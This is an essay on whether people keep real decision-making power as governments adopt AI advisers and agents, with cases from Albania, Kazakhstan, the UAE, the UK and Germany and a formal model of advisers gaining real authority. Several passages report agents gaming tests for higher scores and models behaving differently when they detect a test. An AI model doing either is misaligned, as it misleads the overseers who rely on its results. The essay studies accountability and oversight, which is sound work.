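# Human agency when AI advisers and agents take part in government and politics

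## What does it mean for people to keep agency in government and politics?

In politics, human agency is people's capacity to make, and later change, the choices that shape collective outcomes. Voters exercise it when they remove a government, parliaments when they amend a law, and officials when they refuse a permit. Governments now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems and let some of them carry out administrative work, and political campaigns use them to talk to voters. It is unclear whether people still make the decisions, and this is hard to measure. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metric exists for tracking the erosion they worry about. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux puts agency before other goods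 because people need it to "set and pursue every other value that we care about".

Suppose a transport minister has to award forty road-repair contracts, and several hundred companies have bid. An AI system scores the bids on price, past performance and delivery time, then gives the minister a ranked list for each contract, with a paragraph of reasons for each company. She spends an afternoon on the lists and signs all forty awards, each to the company ranked first. Did the minister or the AI system decide who got the contracts?

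Legally, the minister decided, because her signature makes the award valid. She had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but may not have had real authority, meaning effective control over the result. That depends on whether she would have signed just as readily for another company if the system had put it first, and whether she opened any of the lower-ranked bids. If she would have signed anything and opened nothing, her signature was a formality. Even then, the system did not necessarily decide, because somebody in the ministry, or at the firm that sold the software, chose how much price should count against delivery time. That person may have settled more of the forty awards than the minister did, without knowing the name of a single bidder.

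Albania has come closest to this example in practice. In September 2025 Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that a bot called Diella would award all public tenders. The prime minister, Edi Rama, has also described a much smaller role. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports him saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. A government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, likewise promises that technology will be used at every step of procurement and that people will make the decisions throughout. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist told the broadcaster that it was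 "just a chatbot". According to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the head of Albania's procurement agency said almost a year after the appointment that the project was still in development, with its technical specifications barely drafted. So the best-known AI minister has, as far as reporters can establish, awarded no tenders, though there is a real dispute over who would answer for it.

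### From language model to agent

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone or something else acts. Delegation is when a principal gives a task or decision to another, within stated limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, argues that delegation not only divides up a job but also transfers authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. A minister who asks for a summary of the bids has delegated some reading, but a minister who signs whichever bid is listed first has delegated the choice, probably without meaning to.

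An AI adviser informs, summarises, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and acts on the world with tools. The term "agent" has no settled definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) show in *Defining AI Agents* by comparing two companies' versions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises a model that directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition includes a principal, someone the agent acts for, and Anthropic's does not, which is a large difference for politics.

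A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one request to the next and starts nothing on its own, so it is neither an adviser nor an agent. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it inputs, tools and memory. The inputs can include documents, databases and its principal's instructions. The tools work because the model can write out a request ("look up this company in the register") that another program carries out. The memory is usually a set of files in which the model leaves notes for later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the program that runs all this a "harness" and describes its central cycle, in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats.

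In the ministry, the cycle might begin when the model receives the bids for contract 12 and an instruction to complete the award. It finds that one bidder's insurance certificate is missing, writes a request to search the register, and gets nothing useful back. It drafts an email to the bidder, which the harness sends, and saves a note that the certificate is outstanding. The next morning it reads the note, finds the certificate in the inbox, corrects the scores and, if the ministry has given it permission, files the award notice. The same model with the same scores is an adviser if the harness stops at the ranked list and an agent if the harness goes on to file the notice. People set that boundary, and *Risks and Controls* calls what lies inside it the "action space", meaning the tools, permissions and systems within the agent's reach.

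An AI agent can have autonomy in how it does a task or in which tasks it takes on. An agent that can check bids in any order and by any method has the first kind, but it may have none of the second. It would have the second if it concluded from traffic data that the country needed a new bypass and opened a tender for one. Most public worry about "autonomous AI" concerns the second kind, while most of what ministries could buy today offers the first. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy differently. It counts an agent as delegated as long as some principal keeps the authority to revoke its goals or override it, and as autonomous once nobody does, regardless of how much it can do unaided. This is a useful minimum standard but a low one, since a ministry that kept the right to switch its system off would still count as the principal even if it no longer had anyone able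 to evaluate a bid.

As of late 2026, the published tests of AI agents that Lassiter and Bent survey cover software engineering, scientific research, website navigation and customer service. Only customer service much resembles the work of a government office. Tomašev and colleagues assume that an agent may execute a financial trade, delete a database or email an outsider, and they single out these actions because they are hard to undo. It is harder to establish how reliable agents are than what they can do. Lassiter and Bent report that agents often find shortcuts that raise their test scores, and that evaluations seldom catch or penalise this. They also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues whose findings may matter more to a ministry than any benchmark score. Some users in the study misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give instructions because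 they could not tell how far it would go.

### Three roles, and what people would lose in each

An AI system that advises an official threatens the official's control over a choice, even though the official still signs off on it. The minister sees five companies per contract. If the system dropped a sixth because its documents were in an unusual format, she has no reason to suspect that one is missing. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, meaning power over which options reach the decision-maker. Boudreaux thinks it is the subtlest way AI could erode agency, because people don't know about the options that were removed. The procedure stays the same, and the minister may well feel more in command than before, because the system has reduced hundreds of bids to a list she has time to read.

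An AI system that acts as a delegate makes decisions that people would otherwise make. Suppose a ministry lets it award every contract below a certain value, then raises that limit. Each step saves time and may be sensible. But people lose the individual decisions first and later, perhaps, the ability to take them back, because officials who no longer evaluate bids forget how. Moon and Boudreaux call this path disenfranchisement, meaning that fewer humans hold decision-making roles.

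In the third role, an AI system is a player in a contest for power, and other participants have to respond to its moves. Suppose the road companies also use agents, which test hundreds of versions of each bid against a guess at the ministry's scoring rule, while the ministry's agent revises the rule to keep up. The contract goes to the company with the best bidding software. The ministry and the companies may each be satisfied with their own agents, yet no person chose that outcome or the standard behind it. Elections and negotiations between states have the same structure, with far more at stake. Moon and Boudreaux describe a more formal version, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and in effect become members of the groups that decide.

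How much of this third role already exists is debatable. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The claim is about function and doesn't imply that the systems are persons. But the paper's examples include screening job applicants, deciding loans and executing trades, and in each case an employer, bank or fund could switch the system off. Such systems look more like delegates whose principals have stopped supervising them. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) describes a stranger case, Moltbook, an internet forum launched in January 2026 and supposedly reserved for AI agents. Many of the exchanges were authentic, but others came from people pretending to be agents, which suggests that even identifying who is taking part may be a problem.

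### Whose agency?

Officials, institutions and the electorate each have a different kind of agency, and an AI system can increase one while reducing another. An individual official has agency when she can choose on her own judgment. An institution such as a ministry or a parliament has it when it can form a policy, carry it out and correct its mistakes even as its staff change. The electorate has it when citizens can choose who governs them and remove those who govern badly.

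Suppose a head of government replaces procurement staff with AI agents. His orders used to pass through dozens of civil servants, any of whom could refuse or ask for the instruction in writing. Organisation theorists call the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought the "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues write that safety filters and system instructions define this zone in current AI systems, and that the model complies with anything that does not trigger a hard rule. An AI agent might well carry out an order to favour companies from loyal districts if it were worded as a regional development criterion. The leader would then have gained agency, while the ministry would have lost its capacity to object and citizens would have lost a check on his power that most of them never knew about.

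Albania's arrangement is somewhat like this. The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers, but made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". DW interpreted this as giving him control of an entity that did not legally exist. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system around it lacks integrity.

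A leader can also gain by seeming to give control away. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model legislators who can set a policy themselves or hand it to an expert bureaucrat, and who care how voters will judge that choice at the next election. They identify conditions under which delegation gives politicians some plausible deniability. Their expert is human, but a ranking system would seem to provide deniability at least as well because, unlike a bureaucrat, it cannot give a parliamentary committee a different account of events on its own initiative.

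AI can also shift agency from officials to citizens, and this is the best argument for Diella. Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins" in which everybody knows somebody. If Diella worked, ministers would lose the discretion to favour their relatives, and citizens would gain agency. But part of that discretion passes to whoever builds and runs the system, who could then favour people they know. Special prosecutors have placed the director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, and her deputy under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. These are accusations, and El País (Uruguay) reports that nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella itself for fraud.

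### Why delegation is not a loss in itself

Democracies depend on delegation. A citizen who had to examine forty road contracts herself would control less of public life than one who elects somebody to do it, because she would have less time for other public matters. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, treats parliamentary government as a particular form of delegation. The 2003 book of the same title compares 17 West European countries and traces the delegation of power through four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. The minister's ranking system adds a fifth stage. The first four are acceptable because those who delegate power can take it back, which depends on a mandate, accountability and recall.

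A mandate means that someone entitled to decide has granted the task and stated its limits. The transport minister in the example has a mandate to choose contractors, but nobody has asked whether it lets her delegate that choice to a supplier's software.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A minister is accountable to parliament in this sense, because parliament can question her and call for her resignation. Publishing a ranking system's scoring formula would not be enough, because, as Bovens points out, transparency does not by itself involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. AI systems fall short on consequences. A ranking system can be made to produce reasons on demand, but fining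 or dismissing it does not punish it, so a person has to face the consequences, and that person needs to have had enough control to deserve them. Albania's opposition put the problem crudely when it asked whom the police would arrest if the country's virtual minister enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

Recall means that the principal can take the task back in time for it to matter. This depends partly on whether the delegate's actions can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which one can undo, with sending it, and they want stricter controls on actions like sending. Signing a road contract is also hard to undo. Recall also requires reversibility, the practical ability to return the decision to human hands. For road contracts, this means the ministry must still employ people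 who can judge a bid.

Human delegates often fail these tests as well. Strøm counts ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the weaknesses of parliamentary government, and a fair comparison is between the AI system and the procurement office as it is, including its nepotism. But human delegates and AI systems fail in different ways. The classic problem with human delegates is that they have motives of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. They worry more about objectives that designers specify badly. For example, if designers rewarded a system for avoiding legal challenges, it might learn to prefer large companies over small ones without any bribery or nepotism, and nobody would think to check for that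 preference.

Some parts of politics may also be impossible to delegate under any mandate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical personal AI, trained on a citizen's beliefs and preferences, that debates and votes for her in a legislature of millions of such proxies and consults her on the issues she cares about most. She could instruct it, question it and replace it. But some theorists hold that part of the worth of democracy lies in citizens working out together what they want. If they are right, she needs to take part in that process herself, even if she controls her proxy.

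## What do AI advisers and agents do in governments now?

Governments mostly use AI for advice. Officials ask chatbots for summaries, research and ideas, then write the briefing or make the decision themselves. Two governments have each given an AI system a title, one in the cabinet and the other on the board of a state fund. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its government's work to AI agents. So far, the more ambitious the announcement, the less evidence there is that an AI system has made any decisions. Officials do use AI for advice, but this leaves so few records that outsiders can seldom tell how much difference it makes.

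### Chatbots as advisers

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published in April 2026 by the German and Swiss advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gathers what outsiders can learn about chatbot use in the governments of Germany, Switzerland and the UK. All three publish registers of their AI tools. The registers can show that a department has a chatbot for summarising documents, but not what officials asked it or what they did with the answers. Official disclosure is also patchy. Swiss media have repeatedly mentioned a federal chatbot called GovGPT, but government websites have not. When members of the German party Die Linke asked in parliament about AI, the government replied in October 2025 largely by pointing them to material it had already published.

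Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, in particular Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he had so far used no AI chatbots in his role as minister.

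Both statements can be true if the ministry treats those hours as private. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how those hours could fall outside his job, and it is probably right, unless Wildberger consults Claude only about his personal life. Under the ministry's interpretation, nobody outside can inspect the conversations most likely to shape policy. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery's answer was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published.

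Wildberger supplies the raw material and goes over it several times, so this doesn't mean that Claude runs German digital policy. He gives the material much more scrutiny than the transport minister in the earlier example gave her forty contracts. But Claude may add new ideas in every round, and it would be hard for anyone, including him, to work out later which parts of a policy came from Claude.

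The magazine New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He asked for podcasts to appear on, for a definition of digital inclusion, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. Most of this looks like preparation for an interview, although the last question assumes that adoption is slow and asks the model to explain why. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland, so Kyle's seven questions are nearly the whole public record of ministers' prompts in the three countries.

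Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has described using AI for work closer to law-making. He said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension" project and that its output was astonishing, even down to specific wording. He didn't name the tool, and there is no public evidence that any of its wording reached the bill.

It is hard to prove that AI influenced a policy, even when the policy is public. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind the numbers and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, though with a warning that it was very simplistic. AlgorithmWatch calls this case extreme and "admittedly unprovable". An official in a hurry could have come up with a crude formula without AI.

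AlgorithmWatch describes its findings as preliminary and doesn't claim that officials have handed their decisions to chatbots. The missing prompts still matter, because in its small tests, changing the politician's name in the prompt sometimes changed a model's assessment of the evidence. It also cites Tangi and colleagues (2025), who found that officials already widely use generative AI without documenting it. If so, the registers omit much of officials' use of AI.

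### Redbox, and an adviser for a whole cabinet

Redbox was a British government chatbot that officials could use to do research and summarise documents, with better data security than a public chatbot. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. An average of about five weekly messages per user suggests occasional use more than constant reliance, though some people may have used it very heavily. By October the government was winding Redbox down. Commercial products had overtaken it, especially after Microsoft made Copilot Chat freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office is replacing Redbox with Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to give ChatGPT Enterprise to 2,500 civil servants.

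British officials already depended on American models before the closure, because Redbox was partly a layer of software that Accenture had helped build around models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government team that ran this layer could log prompts, set standing instructions and compare use across departments. Whether departments can still do those things depends on what their suppliers offer and what their contracts allow, which seems to me a larger change than the switch of brand would suggest.

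The UAE is building AI advice into its cabinet. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI assistants that the prime minister unveiled in September 2026. The assistants analyse policies, legislation and strategies, estimate their impact and compare them with practice abroad. They also link each new topic to past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on every subject. The system will also run continuously and monitor how ministries implement Cabinet decisions.

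The ministers still formally make the decisions, but they all get recommendations from the same source, which also reports on how earlier decisions turned out. Wildberger's chatbot, by contrast, advises one man, who can ignore it. Ministers could come to depend on this single source both for their options and for information about whether its past advice was good. A published count of the recommendations they reject would help to show how much they still decide, but The National's report mentions no plan for one.

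### A minister without a ministry

Diella, Albania's AI minister, started in 2025 as a chatbot that helped people get public documents on e-Albania, the state's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama promised to let it award all public tenders. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that his government had given no details of how people would supervise Diella or what would stop someone from manipulating it.

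By February 2026, Diella's promised role had narrowed to the fast data processing described earlier. In an El País report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, said Diella was meant to detect irregularities among bidders and check whether they meet the requirements to bid. He also thought it was too early to judge the project. Screening bidders is a smaller job than awarding contracts, but a company that fails the screening still can't win the contract.

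A year after its appointment, Diella had no building, staff or budget of its own. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that AKSHI, the state IT agency, runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called it a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

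The prosecution of AKSHI's leaders has damaged the project more than any technical delay. Special prosecutors allege that officials there took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. According to Digi24, the accusations include kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a procurement. No court has established any of this, but the alleged intimidation illustrates a limit of using an impartial system to award contracts. The system can rank only the bids it receives, so if someone frightens a competitor into withdrawing, the contract can still go to the wrong company.

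Diella, the AI minister, is also the subject of a lawsuit over its appearance. The actress Anila Bisha lent her face and voice to the e-Albania assistant under a contract that, according to the Greek news site Newsit, covered only that portal and ended on 31 December 2025. She sued the prime minister, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company before anyone had brought a court case over a contract Diella awarded. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she wants €1 million, and that a Tirana administrative court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd and welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

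In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports his view that every decision with public impact needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. This is a good standard, and Diella doesn't clearly meet it. ABC Color reports that the government never made a particular person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The decree that made Rama responsible for Diella covers the system as a whole, but perhaps not a particular award.

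### A director that may not be allowed to direct

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, holds the state's stakes in oil and gas, mining, transport and energy companies. The government is its only shareholder and the prime minister chairs its board. In October 2025 the fund presented an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Unveils Region's First AI-Powered Board Member with Voting Rights* quoted the fund as saying that technology and people "are starting to make decisions together". SKAI analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other material from the fund's archives.

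Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, independently reported that SKAI has a vote, and the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, described SKAI as a voting member at the first meeting it joined. The annual report of the fund, Samruk-Kazyna, in *Board of Directors and its Committees*, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025 and lists it as taking part in six of the seven board meetings held after that. The report's table records attendance but not how anyone voted.

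The board's powers include setting the price of the fund's shares, borrowing sums worth 1% or more of the fund's equity, and buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). At the end of 2025, SKAI served on the board with seven people. If the board decides by simple majority, SKAI can at most turn a four-to-three decision into a tie when everyone votes, but it casts the deciding vote when one person is absent and the other six split evenly.

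Ospanov, a lawyer at a Kazakh firm, doubts that the law allows this, because Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies permits only a natural person to be a director. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that, under the special law on the fund, its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this settles who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. He also asks who signs SKAI's ballot and whether it counts towards the quorum when the board votes in absentia, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025.

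Somebody has to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and perhaps sign for it, and that person may really control its vote. According to *Board of Directors*, from Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, SKAI runs on infrastructure that keeps all its data on the fund's premises. This protects confidential data, but the board's job is to supervise the fund's management. If staff who answer to management prepare what SKAI reads, managers have some influence over a board member that is supposed to supervise them.

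The fund's later descriptions are more modest. The sustainability report counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft Hong Kong listing document for the Kazakh state railway, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis". According to the annual report, the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI on its board in August 2026. SKAI is most likely an AI adviser whose recommendation somebody records as a vote, but only the board's minutes could confirm this.

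Citizens have no obvious way to challenge that vote. According to Ospanov, a director who was absent or voted against a board decision can challenge it in court, and so can a shareholder whose rights or interests it harms. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a decision made with SKAI's participation proves invalid. The Kazakh public, for whose benefit the fund exists, cannot negotiate such promises.

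### The UAE's plan for AI agents

The UAE has the most ambitious plan for AI agents in government. On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and described models that can run a series of actions without human intervention, according to the state news agency WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026).

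In May, the Cabinet took three steps towards this target, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). It told every ministry and federal entity to set up a team under its own minister or head, approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees. In November it approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as letting the technology manage tasks and processes "with little human intervention".

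Residents will first meet the programme through Mira, an assistant that should let them deal with the government in their own words from March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) lists its initial areas as work permits, passports, health care and education. The announcements don't make clear how much Mira or the agents behind it will do to decide whether a permit is granted, beyond taking requests and filling in forms. None of this coverage describes an agent already granting or refusing a permit on its own.

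The UAE's leadership has described the programme in two quite different ways. When Sheikh Mohammed announced it, he said AI was no longer a tool: "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (Computer Weekly, *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy. Its guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

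The two lines could both hold if ministers set the rules for work permits and agents decided each application. Leaders would keep their agency, and might gain some, since agents would carry out a new rule everywhere at once. But a machine would still decide each applicant's case, which would not reassure her. If an agent prepared the file and an official decided, that would also fit "human leads", but not "decides, executes".

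The official wording has moved a little towards this milder version. The April plan referred to autonomous decision-making, while the November strategy, as reported in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. The National's first report of the strategy calls it one for "assistive AI", though this may only be a difference in translation from Arabic. But *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still describes the ambition as an active role for AI in everyday operations and decision-making.

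How much human agency is at stake depends on what the government counts towards its 50% target. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the target is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables, particularly simple, high-volume ones. He expects trust and accountability problems to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The strategy's other targets are also hard to interpret. It promises to cut the time for government operations by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. Accuracy can rise by 90% only if it is now about 53% or lower. The planners may mean 90% fewer errors, which would be a sensible goal if they published the current error rate.

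Sheikh Mohammed said that the performance of ministers and directors general during the two years would depend on their ability to adopt the new systems and how fast they implement them. A minister who leaves a decision to humans because the cases are difficult may therefore appear to be behind schedule. But the April plan calls for continuous assessment of performance and impact before wider rollout, which could correct for this if the assessors are willing to slow the rollout.

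WAM's accounts of the April plan and the November strategy name no official who can overrule an agent and no procedure by which a resident can ask for a human decision. Such rules may exist anyway, because cabinet announcements seldom describe complaints procedures and existing routes of appeal may still apply. The August workshop also covered "task classification frameworks", which could be where officials decide how much freedom an agent gets. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, recommended in Computer Weekly sorting decisions into those that are fully automatic, those with human review, and those that people lead throughout. Residents would need to see how decisions were sorted to know which kind they had received.

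FedAI could make AI agents easier to control because it gives federal bodies a single secure point of access to AI, where the government could in principle record what every agent does and stop any that misbehaves. But stopping all of them would be much harder once half of the state's operations ran through the platform, because people would have to take back the work the same day. For that, the programme that trains 80,000 employees to use AI tools would also have to maintain their ability to decide a permit without them.

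### The cases compared

| Case | Task | Who formally decides | What record exists | How a citizen can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German digital minister's chatbot use | Structures his thoughts and adds ideas | The minister | His own account in an interview; his ministry reports no official use | A freedom of information request produced no prompts |
| UK technology secretary's ChatGPT use | Answered his questions | The minister | Seven prompts | Freedom of information requests; the government rejected broader ones |
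| Redbox, UK (closed) | Research and summaries for officials | Officials and ministers | A register entry and usage figures | Only by challenging the official's decision, without knowing what part the tool played |
| Cabinet AI Advisor, UAE | Recommends a course on each subject before the Cabinet | The Cabinet | A public description of the system; no known record of advice that ministers rejected | No route announced |
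| Diella, Albania | First all tender awards, later only data processing; still in development | People, according to Rama | A decree making Rama responsible; no known awards | No award to contest yet; the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Analyses board material and has a vote | The board, where SKAI is one of eight members | Attendance at six of seven meetings in 2025; no published votes | No direct route; directors and the sole shareholder, the government, can sue |
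| Federal AI agents, UAE | Planned for half of sectors, services and operations | Unclear for individual cases | Targets and Cabinet announcements | No override or appeal procedure announced |

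## When does an adviser decide in place of the official it advises?

In most of these cases, an AI system advises and a person formally decides. But the adviser in effect decides when it has better information about the options than the official does and she has no time, or sees no reason, to study them herself. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, even if she keeps the right to reject the advice.

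Economists described this problem in human organisations long before governments used AI advisers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They note that a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. A principal can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she would probably replace his choice with a worse one. She therefore sensibly approves whatever he proposes, and he has real authority without formal authority.

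### How a better adviser gains real authority

Aghion and Tirole's model can be applied to one of the transport minister's road contracts. She studies the bids and finds the best one with probability E, or else learns nothing. The AI system finds the bid that is best by its own criteria with probability e. That bid also suits the minister with probability a and is otherwise worth nothing to her. If her study succeeds, she picks the winner herself. If it fails and the system has a recommendation, she follows it, because a chance of a good road is better than no road. The system therefore holds real authority with probability (1−E)e.

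Studying bids takes time. Suppose that the right bid is worth 1 to her and that the effort of studying subtracts E²/2, so that each further bit of certainty is harder to gain than the last. Her expected payoff is then E + (1−E)ae − E²/2. She would get ae on average just by following the system, so a little more study adds 1−ae per unit of E, while the effort subtracts E. She stops where the two are equal, at E = 1−ae. She therefore studies less when the system is better or when she trusts it more.

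The table compares a weak system with a strong one when she believes that its recommendations suit her 90% of the time.

| | Weak system (e = 0.5) | Strong system (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minister finds the best bid herself | 55% | 14.5% |
| Chance that the system holds real authority | about 23% | about 81% |
| Her payoff if the recommendations do suit her 90% of the time | 0.60 | 0.87 |
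| Her payoff if they suit her only 50% of the time | 0.51 | 0.54 |

With the strong system, the minister gives up most of the decisions and is much better off as a result. This is the best case for AI advice, and within the model she has no reason to mind giving them up.

But she has to be right about a, how often the recommendations suit her. If they suit her only half the time, the strong system gives her 0.54 instead of the 0.87 she expects, which is still slightly more than she would get from the weak system. Below 45%, she would do better with the weak system because she would have kept reading the bids.

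Suppose the official then discovers that the recommendations suit her only half the time. If she can still judge bids as easily as before, her chance of finding the best one rises to 52.5%, and her payoff rises to 0.61. But if years of following the system have made studying bids twice as hard for her, her chance rises only to about 26%, and her payoff barely changes from 0.54.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that learning is all or nothing, that the minister's success is independent of the system's, and that choosing a bad bid does no harm beyond losing the benefit of a good one. If one bid would be ruinous, blind approval might no longer be sensible. Aghion and Tirole point out that she could then refuse to sign until the adviser showed that its choice was not the ruinous one, so formal authority is useful even to a minister who knows nothing about the bids.

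The example also holds e fixed, whereas in their model it varies. A human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him does less research, which gives her a reason to leave him alone. Software doesn't do less research when it is likely to be overruled, so a minister with an AI adviser can check as much as she likes without making the advice worse.

The minister may not have the time, though. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a boss with many subordinates, where effort spent on one makes it harder to supervise the next. If the burden on the minister depends on her total effort across forty contracts, she has to divide the 55% from the weak-system example among them, which leaves her about a 1.4% chance of finding the best bid for any one contract. Even the weak system then has real authority almost every time it has something to recommend. Urgency also adds to the adviser's authority,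 because a boss checks less carefully when a decision will lose its value sooner, and doesn't check at all if she trusts her adviser enough.

A cabinet may check a recommendation less carefully than a single minister would, even though more people could notice a mistake. Ministers who all benefit from a good decision may each leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that with an effort cost like the one above, adding principals (here, ministers) reduces control overall. Disagreement can help, because a minister who distrusts her colleagues' aims has more reason to study the file herself. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, which gives all ministers the same recommendation, would probably face the most scrutiny on subjects where the ministers already disagree.

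Real authority is hard to measure, as Aghion and Tirole admit. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, although subordinates may never propose what they expect to be refused. They also suggest finding out whom people lobby. If road companies stopped lobbying the minister and started hiring consultants who knew the ranking software, that would be good evidence that the software determined the winners.

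### When a better AI system leads to worse decisions

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model an organisation whose head gives a decision either to a human or to an AI system. The AI system's choices are closer to what the head wants than the human's are. But the human can learn useful things about the options, and will make the effort only if it is likely to affect the result.

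Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a head who needs this effort from an official is more likely to leave the official in charge. The head also invests less in making the AI system reliable, and may even adopt a biased one, because an official who can't count on a good answer from the system has to look for one herself.

The road contract shows how this could hurt the public. Citizens want the best bid to win, and they don't lose the time the minister spends studying the bids. Suppose the recommendations actually suit her 90% of the time. With a very poor system (e = 0.2), she studies hard and the best bid wins about 85% of the time. With the weak system from the table, she studies less and the best bid wins 75% of the time. With the strong system, it wins 88% of the time. So replacing the very poor system with the weak one makes the decisions worse, although the minister is happier with it.

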